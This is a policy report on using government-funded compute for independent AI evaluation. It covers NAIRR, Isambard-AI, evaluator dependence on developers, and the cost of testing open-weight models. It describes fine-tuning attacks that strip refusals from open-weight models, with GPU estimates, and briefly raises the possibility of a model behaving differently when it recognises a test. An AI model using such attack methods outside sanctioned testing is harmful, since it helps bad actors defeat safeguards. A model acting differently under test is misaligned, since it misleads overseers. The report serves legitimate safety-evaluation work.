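# Public research compute for independent AI evaluators

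## What do independent evaluators depend on AI developers for?

Public compute is computing capacity that a government funds and provides to researchers free or below cost. Examples include the National AI Research Resource in the United States and the Isambard-AI supercomputer in the United Kingdom. One proposed use is the independent testing of AI models. Outside testers often need the company that developed a model to give them access, pay for their usage and explain how the model works. Several researchers have argued that governments could reduce this dependence by supplying the computing themselves.

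A developer is the company or group that trained a model. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Others keep the weights on their own servers, and outsiders use these closed models through a chat product or an API. An API is an interface that lets a customer's program send inputs and receive outputs, usually for a fee per token (a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). An evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer that tests a model's capabilities, its risks or the strength of its safeguards. Examples include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and the British government's AI Security Institute.

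Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model will help a stranger write ransomware. She writes 500 requests, phrases each in ten ways, and sends every version ten times because the model's answers vary between runs. Then she counts how many of the 50,000 answers contain working help. This test uses black-box access, which means she sees only the model's outputs for the inputs she chose. With white-box access, she could also inspect and change the model's weights and internal activity. In a fine-tuning attack, for example, she would train the model further on a few hundred answers that comply with such requests and see whether it stops refusing.

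*AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post from the blog AI Lab Watch, explains why evaluators should get more access than ordinary users. If a tester fails to draw out a dangerous ability with the safety filters switched off, users who face the filters will probably fail too. A tester who faces the same filters as users learns much less from failing.

The ransomware test needs five things that a developer may control.

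| Need | In the ransomware test | Could public compute supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The version under test, ideally with its filters off | No |
| Computing or API credits | 50,000 answers, or the machine time to produce them | Yes, if the evaluator can run the weights |
| Payment | Salaries, specialist data, machine bills | Only the machine bills |
| Permission | Leave to attack the safeguards and to publish what happened | No |
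| Information | Whether a separate filter blocked an answer; whether the model met the questions in training | No |

Time on public supercomputers is usually granted in GPU-hours (one graphics processor for one hour), and evaluators can use it to test only models that they can load onto the machine. A closed model runs on its developer's hardware, and evaluators pay for its answers by the token, a charge that a supercomputer allocation does not cover.

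### What developers supply at present

In July 2026 Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported complaints from people who test the most capable models. Researchers often share a single rate-limited API endpoint with other testers, and some said their time with a model before release had shrunk from weeks to days. These two limits compound. At a hypothetical cap of ten requests a minute, the ransomware test's 50,000 requests would take about three and a half days, or more than seventeen if five groups shared the endpoint equally.

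Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told the outlet that companies give access to their private models voluntarily and that "as a result, you have to stay on their good side." He thought the testers' other difficulties, including rushed schedules, restricted APIs and the high cost of benchmarks, were "downstream of this problem". If he is right, free compute would reduce evaluators' expenses but leave them dependent on the companies' goodwill. The article names few of its testers and gives no count of them or of the days they lost, so it is better evidence that the complaint exists than of how common it is.

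In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had given it non-public access and compute credits to support its evaluation research. It also asked readers not to describe its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as an audit. It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right to tell outsiders what it found. It could not fine-tune GPT-4, and it tested versions earlier than the one OpenAI released.

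METR is funded by donations, including some from the AI Security Institute, and by a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it does use what it calls "significant free tokens". Its rules on donors seem to have tightened. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once said it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, within limits, but it now declines them from anyone at a frontier AI company. METR has kept the free access, although Barnes had listed it among the incentives that might work against METR's independence.

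METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluation reports, dated from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve carry the label "Partnership". The other three, labelled "No company involvement", all concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese model families whose developers publish weights. This split is what one would expect if open weights let evaluators work without the developer. However, fifteen reports from one organisation are a small sample, and METR says that it occasionally tests released models of any kind without their developers.

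METR now asks developers for internal information as well as access to models, and a supercomputer can supply neither. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers). They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their models were improving.

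METR documented the terms of that exercise unusually well in a footnote. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR counts as an improvement on earlier arrangements. They could, however, redact non-public information about themselves, and they could withdraw without a public announcement until they approved that information for publication. METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this affected both the exercise's design and smaller decisions along the way. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and in some cases it dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR still stands by its conclusions.

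In the autumn, METR spent about eleven weeks analyzing internal Anthropic data and estimated that the company was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* noted that Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates.

An evaluator in this position can still publicly contradict a developer on a central point. In May 2026 METR (2026), which receives tokens from Anthropic, published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the company had not adequately supported its case. Its objections included Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey with problems of sample size, question design and framing. METR's account of the Frontier Risk Report suggests that the pressure affects smaller decisions, about which redactions to contest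 and which awkward details to leave in. Outsiders cannot easily measure that effect, and METR's public criticism is little evidence of what smaller organisations hold back.

Evaluators without a partnership face the problem of permission sooner. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) summarised a review of seven major developers' policies, which found that none offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers. The terms of service for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not allow researchers to jailbreak the models (use prompts to get around their safeguards), even to assess a threat to national security. Some companies had suspended researchers who reported flaws. Our evaluator could lose her account halfway through her 50,000 requests even if she paid for them all herself.

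Finally, payment covers much more than machines. Barnes named staff as METR's central constraint, since it has to recruit people whom AI companies would pay far more. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. To do this responsibly, Canal said, his team would have to buy such flaws on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. An allocation of GPU-hours would free the money an evaluator now spends on renting processors, but it would not cover salaries or the purchase of software flaws.

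### The 2020 case for public machines

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) asked governments to fund computing for academics so that academics could verify companies' claims. This request, in section 4.3, is the last of ten recommendations on how outsiders might check developers' statements. The report has dozens of contributors, and Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI at the time. The section acknowledges that other writers had already asked for public computing credits for universities. Its own contribution was to base the case on one benefit, the scrutiny of industry.

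1. Companies have far more computing than universities.
2. Checking a claim about a large AI system can itself take a lot of computing.
3. People outside industry therefore cannot check some of the claims that companies make.
4. Academics and others with no financial stake would check more of them if they had the machines.
5. Companies' own gifts of computing are too unreliable to close the gap.
6. Governments should therefore pay for it, through credits or through machines of their own.

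Brundage and colleagues treat the gap in computing resources as obvious, though they acknowledge that some academic labs had generous sponsors and that the US Department of Energy then hosted the world's fastest supercomputer. They are less certain how much computing evaluators need. They concede in a footnote that evaluators may need far less than developers, because running a model takes less computing than training it. But they point out that some models had become too large for one computer, and that evaluators may have to run a model many times, which adds up even if each run takes little computing. They also expected evaluators to use AI systems to probe other AI systems, which would take still more computing. They adopt a "conservative assumption" that more computing would help, and admit that it may not hold in every case.

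The claim that academics would use the machines to test other developers' models has the least support. The recommendation covers academic researchers in general, so a university could spend its whole allocation on building a new model. The first use the paper lists is building open-source alternatives to commercial systems, which it defends on its own merits but which is different from testing someone else's model.

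Their objection to corporate generosity is also narrow. They argue that company programmes will grow and shrink with the company's commercial fortunes, so nobody can plan around them. The worry behind Chan's remark, that a tester who needs a company's favour has to keep the company friendly, plays almost no part in section 4.3, although they do describe academics as "financially disinterested".

Brundage and colleagues also assume, without saying so, that the evaluator has a copy of the model. They wrote when, in their words, AI research was subject to "largely-open publication", and they pictured outside evaluators running a commercial system locally to find faults that remote testing would miss. Evaluators without the weights cannot do this and must rely on black-box testing through an API, which they note can be done without significant computing on the evaluator's side. By their own account,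 then, a shortage of computing is not the main obstacle to testing a closed model. They did not present computing as a cure-all, and they added that governments should weigh the expense against other uses of public money.

### Did the compute gap reduce scrutiny?

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap between academia and industry using a database of about 650 notable machine-learning models. A model counted as notable if it advanced the state of the art, had historical importance or drew many citations. The study excluded models that qualified only through wide use, since companies with large customer bases would dominate that group. Among the quarter of models that used the most computing relative to others of their time, the share produced by academic labs fell from around 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s.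 Teams made up only of industry researchers produced around 81% of these models in 2022.

The difference was even greater among language and image models. Of the 23 released in 2022 with more than a billion parameters (roughly, weights), industry labs working alone built 16 and academic institutions working alone built one. The largest such model from an academically led team, a protein model called ProtT5-XXL, ran on public supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but it used less than 1% as much computing as the largest industrial model.

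Other measurements support this. In papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading conference in the field, teams with industry members reported hardware about five times as powerful as that of other teams. Besiroglu and colleagues also searched the abstracts of about 1.2 million publications from 2012 to 2021 for words such as "GPU" and "large-scale". Where such words became 10% more frequent in a topic, the share of papers by purely academic teams fell by 1.73%. This is a correlation between vocabulary and authorship, and the researchers acknowledge that academics may prefer varied topics that need less computing. All these data series end in 2021 or 2022, so they show how the gap opened but not how wide it is now.

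The paper's abstract refers to "reduced scrutiny of influential models", but its data cover who builds models. It doesn't measure scrutiny, for example by counting independent tests per model or the share of developers' claims that outsiders have reproduced. Its section on scrutiny argues from incentives. Companies may underinvest in finding their own faults because customers understand the risks poorly and the first product to market wins, while academics work at arm's length and like to publish. The paper illustrates this with a 2021 critique of large language models by Emily Bender and colleagues, after which Google reportedly dismissed one of the co-authors. That episode shows what can happen to a critic employed by a developer, but it is only loosely relevant to whether outsiders lack processors.

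The closest available evidence concerns openness. Besiroglu and colleagues took a random sample of NeurIPS papers, picked out the 94 that presented a new model, and checked whether each team had released its code. In their regression, the release rate was about 32 percentage points lower for all-industry teams than for all-academic ones. The sample is small, but it makes sense that outsiders have less to examine when industry builds more of the models and publishes less about each. Giving universities more GPUs would not change what companies choose to publish. Besiroglu and colleagues seem to agree, since they recommend not only public computing but also third-party audits and controlled access for researchers to developers' closed models.

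They also found that after Google released the language model BERT in 2018, weights included, the number of NeurIPS papers studying it or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65 papers, around 3% of the conference. Academics could examine such a model closely without building one, as long as they had the weights and hardware able to run them. BERT was small enough for an ordinary university lab to run. The language models that Brundage and colleagues had in mind in 2020 were too big for any single computer, so downloading one was of little use to a lab without the hardware to run it.

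## What can evaluators do with public machines when a model's weights are open?

Open-weight models have grown far too large for an ordinary university lab to load. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Evaluators need a machine that can hold it, and a public supercomputer is one candidate. Once the model runs on hardware that its developer does not control, they don't need the developer's consent to run large tests on a version that never changes, study the model's internal activity, or train it further to find out whether its safeguards survive.

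### Large tests on a fixed version

Britain's Isambard-AI has 1,362 nodes, or linked servers, according to the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* (2025). Each node has four GPUs with 96 GB of memory apiece, for a total of 384 GB. Suppose our evaluator wants to run a model with one trillion parameters at one byte each. The weights take up 1,000 GB, which requires three nodes. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, which brings the total to about four nodes, or 16 GPUs. A hypothetical grant of 10,000 GPU-hours would run those 16 GPUs for 625 hours, or about 26 days.

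That is plenty for most testing. If each of the 50,000 answers in the ransomware test runs to 1,000 tokens, and the 16 GPUs together produce 2,000 tokens a second, the test takes about seven hours and uses 111 GPU-hours, roughly 1% of the grant. The same test took three and a half days under an API cap of ten requests a minute. She could run it again in twenty languages and still have most of her grant left.

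An evaluator who holds the weights can also be sure that the model stays the same while she tests it. A company can change the model behind an API, or put a new filter in front of it, without telling customers. Sometimes the model becomes unavailable. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Anyone halfway through testing them would have had to stop. Nobody can withdraw a file the evaluator has already downloaded, and a colleague can rerun her test on the same file a year later.

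The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, already tests Chinese open-weight models on machines of its own choosing. It evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month the model came out. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using the API of the developer, Z.ai. CAISI warns that tests through developers' APIs may give different results, especially on safeguards. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and the assessment is dated 8 July.

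CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten longer tasks that required it to develop working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models in the comparison.

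Evaluators who use the same weights may still run different tests. Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2 in two numerical precisions, and CAISI ran the smaller, one-byte version because that seems to be what Z.ai serves to its own users. CAISI then checked its set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. When it left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, scores on the mathematics benchmarks were 5 to 10% lower. Two evaluators with identical files could disagree by that much unless they also publish their settings.

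*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows what evaluators miss when they have to start before a model's weights are released. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published it on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. They say they ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a benchmark of 41 exploit-writing tasks, against 24% for GLM-5.2. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. The estimate of its overall hacking ability is based only on the 41-task benchmark, so it is less certain than the estimates for other models.

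Later testers could run the model themselves. For *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular tested its own copy on three test suites, including open-ended searches for flaws in real targets.

Kimi K3 takes less memory than its parameter count suggests, because Moonshot stores most of the weights in about half a byte each. The download is about 1.56 TB, according to the trade publication Forkast. Holding it in memory would take five Isambard-AI nodes and running the model would take about six, so a 10,000-hour grant would last 17 days. CAISI's assessment gives no parameter count for GLM-5.2, but an evaluator can estimate how many nodes any open model needs by dividing its file size by the 384 GB of memory on each node, rounding up, and adding a node or two for working memory.

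### Studying the model's internals

White-box access lets the evaluator investigate why a model answered as it did. Suppose she suspects that a model refuses her ransomware requests only because it recognises them as a test. She could record its internal activity while it reads test-like requests and ordinary ones, and look for a pattern that separates the two. Then she could suppress that pattern and see whether the refusals disappear. She could not do this to a closed model without its developer's help.

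The records get large quickly. If a model has 60 layers (the successive stages through which it processes text) and each layer produces 7,000 two-byte numbers per token, the records take up 840 KB per token, or 42 TB for the 50 million tokens of the ransomware test. She would not want to send that much data to her own office over the internet, so her analysis has to run next to the model.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded American service, lets researchers read and change the internals of open-weight models that it keeps loaded on its GPUs. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes the service and NNsight, the free software that researchers use to reach it. A researcher writes her experiment on her own computer, specifying which part of the model to read and what to change there. NNsight records these steps as a plan, which the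 developers call an intervention graph, and sends it to NDIF to run on the model.

Many researchers can share one loaded model in this way. Twenty groups each running their own copy of the trillion-parameter model would need 80 Isambard nodes, but four might be enough if they shared one copy and took turns. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also surveyed the research literature and found a growing gap in the study of large models' internals, as one would expect if most groups cannot load such models.

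An evaluator who uses a shared service can study only the models it has loaded. Sharing also helps her less with fine-tuning attacks, because anyone who changes all of a model's weights needs a separate copy.

### Why the model as shipped understates the risk

Developers mostly protect open-weight models by training them to refuse dangerous requests, and a fine-tuning attack can undo that training. The developer cannot recall the copies or monitor what people do with them. A model that refuses 99% of ransomware requests at release may refuse almost none after someone retrains it. CAISI acknowledges this in its work on GLM-5.2. It tried to get around the safeguards only with prompts, did not test any version with the refusals removed, and calls its results a lower bound.

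In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) for two open-weight models, OpenAI accepted that a rigorous assessment should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including by fine-tuning. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before the release. The company trained one version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing requests. It trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking, using the same training system it uses for its own reasoning models.

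Fine-tuning easily cut the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero, and its general abilities held up. On a set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After fine-tuning, it scored above the human expert baseline, which an evaluator who tested only the released version would have missed.

The training did much less to create new abilities. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model, by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. Its gains in hacking were within the margin of error, and no version completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the level it calls "High", at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful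 help in creating known biological threats. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who could spend seven figures in dollars on GPU-hours. At a hypothetical $3 per GPU-hour, a million dollars buys about 333,000 GPU-hours, or 33 grants like our evaluator's. So an outsider could not repeat work of that size on a typical small allocation. She would also lack OpenAI's training system and some of its data. But she has the same weights, and she can look for things OpenAI missed. Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short of the true maximum because their training sets were small and they gave the model only basic tools. The weights will also still be available when attack methods improve.

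Public compute seems well suited to filling one gap in the study. Wallace and colleagues compared their fine-tuned model with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, as their developers released them. They say they lacked the capacity to fine-tune every comparison model too. This makes the rivals look safer than they are, so it probably doesn't undermine OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download. But the paper therefore has no worst-case estimate for the rivals. OpenAI has little reason to pay for one, and an evaluator with enough GPUs could make one without anyone's permission.

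### Can a safeguard survive fine-tuning?

An attacker cannot recover dangerous knowledge by removing a model's refusals if the model never learned it. Researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and UK AISI tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full training data and others on a version without the documents that an automatic filter had linked to dangerous biology. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge.

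The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, which O'Brien and colleagues say is more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. They saw no loss in the models' unrelated abilities. Fine-tuning on harmless text also left the filter's effect intact, although it quickly undid one of the safeguards the team had added after training.

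They also found a serious weakness, which is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt. Another safeguard helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied it with documents.

The study uses multiple-choice and similar questions to measure knowledge of facts related to biological threats, which falls short of the ability to build a weapon. Even this knowledge was hard to measure, because O'Brien and colleagues found that choosing the longest of the four answers in the standard question set was right 46% of the time. They therefore dropped the items that other models could answer without seeing the question.

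Wallace and colleagues reported less encouraging results for filtering. OpenAI had removed hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Yet the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data had not been reduced in the same way. I suspect the two teams' results are compatible, since halving the data on a subject still leaves plenty to learn from, and the teams used different tests on models of very different size. Outsiders can test the effect of filtering on O'Brien and colleagues' models, because the team released versions trained with and without the filter. They have no unfiltered version of gpt-oss to use for the same comparison.

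*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader survey of models that rely on refusals. The researchers attacked 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had a published defence against tampering. They used nine types of attack and tried 40 variations of each, about 7,560 trials in total. They scored how fully and convincingly each model answered harmful requests, from 0 to 1. They counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this rule, an attack could count even if it left a model that agreed to everything but was too damaged to be much help to a criminal.

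At least one attack worked on each model, and each model's worst score was above 0.74. The defences mostly failed. One lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model with that defence scored only 0.18 on the general test before any attack, compared with about 0.45 without it. In smaller trials on models of 32 and 70 billion parameters, the attacks worked about as well as on the 8-billion-parameter versions, or better.

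Hossain and colleagues also give a strong reason to test safeguards independently. They cite a review by Stephen Casper and others, which found that inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other people attacked the same kinds of defence, the best resisted only several hundred steps. Casper was a lead author of *Deep Ignorance* and also contributed to *TamperBench*. The 10,000-step result in *Deep Ignorance* was also reported by a defence's inventors, and *TamperBench* did not test it because the team looked only at safeguards that work through refusal.

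The *TamperBench* experiments ran on a cluster belonging to the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Some of the team also acknowledge resources from the governments of Canada and Ontario and from companies that sponsor a Canadian research institute. So philanthropy can already supply enough computing for thousands of attacks on small models.

### How many GPUs does an attack need?

Apart from OpenAI's work on its own model, these attacks used models with at most 70 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest open models have. Memory is a likely reason. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, needs about 16 bytes per parameter by a common rule of thumb. The weight and its gradient (a number that shows which way to adjust it) take two bytes each. The other 12 hold a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that the training algorithm keeps. Our trillion-parameter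 model therefore needs about 16,000 GB, or 42 Isambard nodes with 168 GPUs in total. Running all of them uses up 10,000 GPU-hours in about 60 hours.

The calculations themselves take surprisingly little time. Training requires about six arithmetic operations for each active parameter and each token. Many of the largest open models, including Kimi K3, are mixtures of experts, which means that each token passes through only a small part of the model. The parameters in that part are the active ones. If our model has 32 billion of them and the evaluator trains it on 100 million tokens, she needs:

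6 × 32 billion × 100 million ≈ 1.9 × 10^19 operations

At 10^14 useful operations a second per GPU, this takes about 53 GPU-hours. Spread evenly over 168 GPUs, it would take 19 minutes.

The assumed speed is modest compared with Isambard-AI's advertised peak, which works out at about 4 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second per GPU. O'Brien and colleagues report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs. If that is the time for one attack, it comes to 34 GPU-hours, close to the 35 that the formula gives.

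The table shows the same calculations for four model sizes on Isambard-AI. It assumes two bytes per parameter to run the two smaller models. The fine-tuning figures are minimums because they leave out the memory the training text takes up.

| Model | GPUs to run it | GPUs for full fine-tuning | How long 10,000 GPU-hours last while fine-tuning | GPU-hours to train on 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
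| 8 billion parameters, all active | 1 | 2 | 208 days | 13 |
| 70 billion, all active | 2 | 12 | 35 days | 117 |
| 1 trillion, 32 billion active | 16 | 168 | 60 hours | 53 |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion, 104 billion active) | 24 | 468 | 21 hours | 173 |

Going from 8 billion parameters to a trillion multiplies the GPU-hours by four and the number of GPUs by 84. The trillion-parameter model takes fewer GPU-hours than the 70-billion one because fewer of its parameters are active. So the evaluator is limited more by the number of GPUs she can hold at once than by the total hours in her grant. If the machine's operator capped her jobs at 16 GPUs, she could query the trillion-parameter model for nearly a month but could not fully fine-tune it.

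Evaluators can manage with fewer GPUs by also using the ordinary processor memory in Isambard's nodes, which the GPUs can access. This brings the total to 864 GB per node. If all of it were used, the trillion-parameter model would fit on 19 nodes instead of 42, but it would train more slowly.

An evaluator can save more memory by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of extra ones, which takes little more memory than running the model. On the small models in *TamperBench*, this method was almost as damaging as full fine-tuning, with average scores of 0.81 and 0.82 respectively. An evaluator who only wants to know whether the refusals can be removed may never need 42 nodes. I would be more careful about relying on this method to find the worst a model could do after someone has trained it in a dangerous skill, because *TamperBench* measured willingness to answer,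 and OpenAI's experiment suggests that new skills are much harder to add.

Total GPU-hours start to matter when the evaluator has to search for the best attack. Testing nine types of attack with 40 variations each takes 360 runs. At 53 GPU-hours per run, that is about 19,000 GPU-hours, nearly twice her grant. Reinforcement learning, the method in OpenAI's experiment, takes even more GPU-hours because the model has to generate the answers it learns from.

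GPU-hours matter even more to researchers who build models to test a defence. Each model in *Deep Ignorance* was trained on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as were used in one attack. By the same arithmetic, training one such model takes around 60,000 GPU-hours. A well-tuned training run would probably need fewer, but still tens of thousands, and the team trained several models. Training such models seems to me a better use of a large public allocation than attacking them afterwards.

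### Is commercial cloud cheap enough?

An evaluator could also rent GPUs from a cloud company, and for much of this work she should. At the same hypothetical price of $3 per GPU-hour, an attack like those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $100, and 360 attacks on an 8-billion-parameter model, with 100 million tokens each, would cost about $14,000. For models of this size, the staff time needed to apply for a public allocation may well cost more than the allocation saves in rent.

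On a model with 70 billion parameters, a single attack needs 12 GPUs and costs about $350, which most research groups could afford. A full search of 360 attacks would cost about $126,000, and a small group would benefit considerably from a public grant to run one.

Running a very large model is also affordable. The ransomware test would cost about $330 on the trillion-parameter model. Even CAISI, a government body, used cloud servers for GLM-5.2, with several types of GPU newer than Isambard's. Other companies also host popular open-weight models and sell access, so an evaluator who needs only black-box access may not have to rent GPUs.

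The evaluator then has to check exactly what she is buying. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Moonshot's own service with a third party's copy of the official weights. Moonshot's service had a safety filter and step-by-step reasoning switched on, and the copy had neither. A difference between the two could therefore come from the filter, the reasoning or both.

Renting from the cloud is harder to justify for full fine-tuning of models with a trillion parameters or more. The calculations for one attack on our example cost only about $160, but the evaluator has to rent all 168 GPUs together, at about $500 an hour, and she keeps paying while she loads the model, fixes crashes and studies the results. Sixty hours would cost $30,000. For Kimi K3, the rent would be about $1,400 an hour. The GPUs also constantly exchange results during training, so the servers need very fast links,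 and she can't just use whichever ones the cloud company has free that day.

A well-funded institute could pay even $30,000, which is less than the price Chris Canal gave for a single unpublished software flaw. A public machine would let a university group with no computing budget do the same work without that expense. Nearly every independent evaluator would be unable to afford commercial cloud for an exercise on the scale Wallace and colleagues assumed, with GPU time worth a million dollars or more.

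## What does the US National AI Research Resource offer evaluators?

In the United States, an evaluator who needs more GPU time than she can rent would probably apply to the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, leads the programme. NAIRR is a shared application system for resources that other organisations provide. A successful applicant may get time on a university supercomputer, credits with a cloud company or access to a developer's model. An evaluator who applies to this public programme can therefore receive credits donated by the company whose model she is testing.

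### From a 2020 law to an operations centre

The idea began with a letter to the research community about the need for national AI computing, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NSF and the White House science office to set up a task force. Its members came from government, universities and private organisations, and included a vice president of Google Cloud. NSF says the task force delivered a phased plan in January 2023 and then dissolved.

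One of the plan's options was a pilot that would run while the full resource was being built. President Biden ordered NSF in October 2023 to start one within 90 days. NSF launched it in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, non-profits and foundations. The pilot was supposed to last two years, according to FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support*. More than two and a half years later, NSF's *Super Intelligence* page still listed it as a pilot. (The page's title follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, which directed NSF to adopt that term.)

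On 1 September 2026 NSF announced an operations centre that will turn the pilot into a lasting service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it, with help from the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts the award at $35 million over five years. The centre will run the application portal, coordinate the organisations that supply machines, and train and support users.

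NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the call for bids to run the centre, rules out using the centre's $7 million a year to buy or operate the machines researchers work on. The centre also may not run competitions to choose new machines. Its budget is about 1% of what NSF invests in AI annually. NSF will review the centre's performance after 24 months, and later payments depend on whether money is available.

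NSF pays for hardware through other awards. It put $20 million into Nexus, a supercomputer at Georgia Tech, and CBS News' *Georgia Tech's new AI supercomputer could help advance medicine* reports that at least 90% of its capacity will go to researchers across the country. The chip company SambaNova (2026) announced in November that a $5 million NSF award would help triple its system at the Texas centre. That system runs trained models for researchers. An evaluator could use a service like this to query an open-weight model without setting it up herself, if the centre hosts that model.

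Congress has not yet passed the CREATE AI Act, which would make NAIRR permanent. The House Science Committee approved an earlier version in September 2024 (Axios, 2024), but it lapsed when that Congress ended. The committee approved the current version 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB2385*, 2025). A bipartisan group of senators has also reintroduced a bill to establish the resource (MeriTalk).

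The unanimous vote may not be enough, because NAIRR has become part of a more contentious package. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, included it in a 269-page draft that would also bar states for three years from regulating how AI models are built. He later split the draft into eleven bills. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported that none had reached the House floor by mid-September, and that Obernolte thought they could be recombined for a vote in December. According to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), House Republicans still hoped in late November to pass the AI legislation before Democrats take control of the chamber on 3 January 2027. If the CREATE AI Act doesn't pass by then, it will have to be reintroduced.

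### How an evaluator gets time

The rules favour universities and non-profits. Everyone on a project must work through an eligible organisation physically based in the United States, though most of the machines are open to foreign citizens. METR, a non-profit in California, appears to qualify. Britain's AI Security Institute does not, unless an American institution runs the project with its own staff. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* page lists start-ups and small businesses as eligible for the May 2024 call only if they held federal grants. The guidance was looser by January 2026, when Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, slides for applicants, that commercial organisations "may be eligible". An evaluation company would have to check the rules for each machine.

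An application then goes through five steps.

1. The evaluator writes a proposal of at most three pages. She sets out her goal, the computing she needs and how she calculated it, the technical support she wants, and her team's experience. She can submit it at any time.
2. At least two reviewers assess it in a roughly monthly round. They consider whether it fits the programme's focus areas, whether the method is feasible, whether the team is ready to start and whether the request is justified.
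3. A committee matches approved projects to machines or credits. It can change the amount or offer a different machine.
4. The evaluator hears the result within three months of applying, and setting up her accounts takes another one to three weeks.
5. She has up to twelve months to use the grant. She sends in progress reports and makes her results public.

An evaluator who applies on the day a model is released might wait more than three months to start testing it. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 just 22 days after the model's release. An evaluator could apply earlier and describe her tests without naming a model, but the organisers ask applicants to submit only when they can use the machine immediately.

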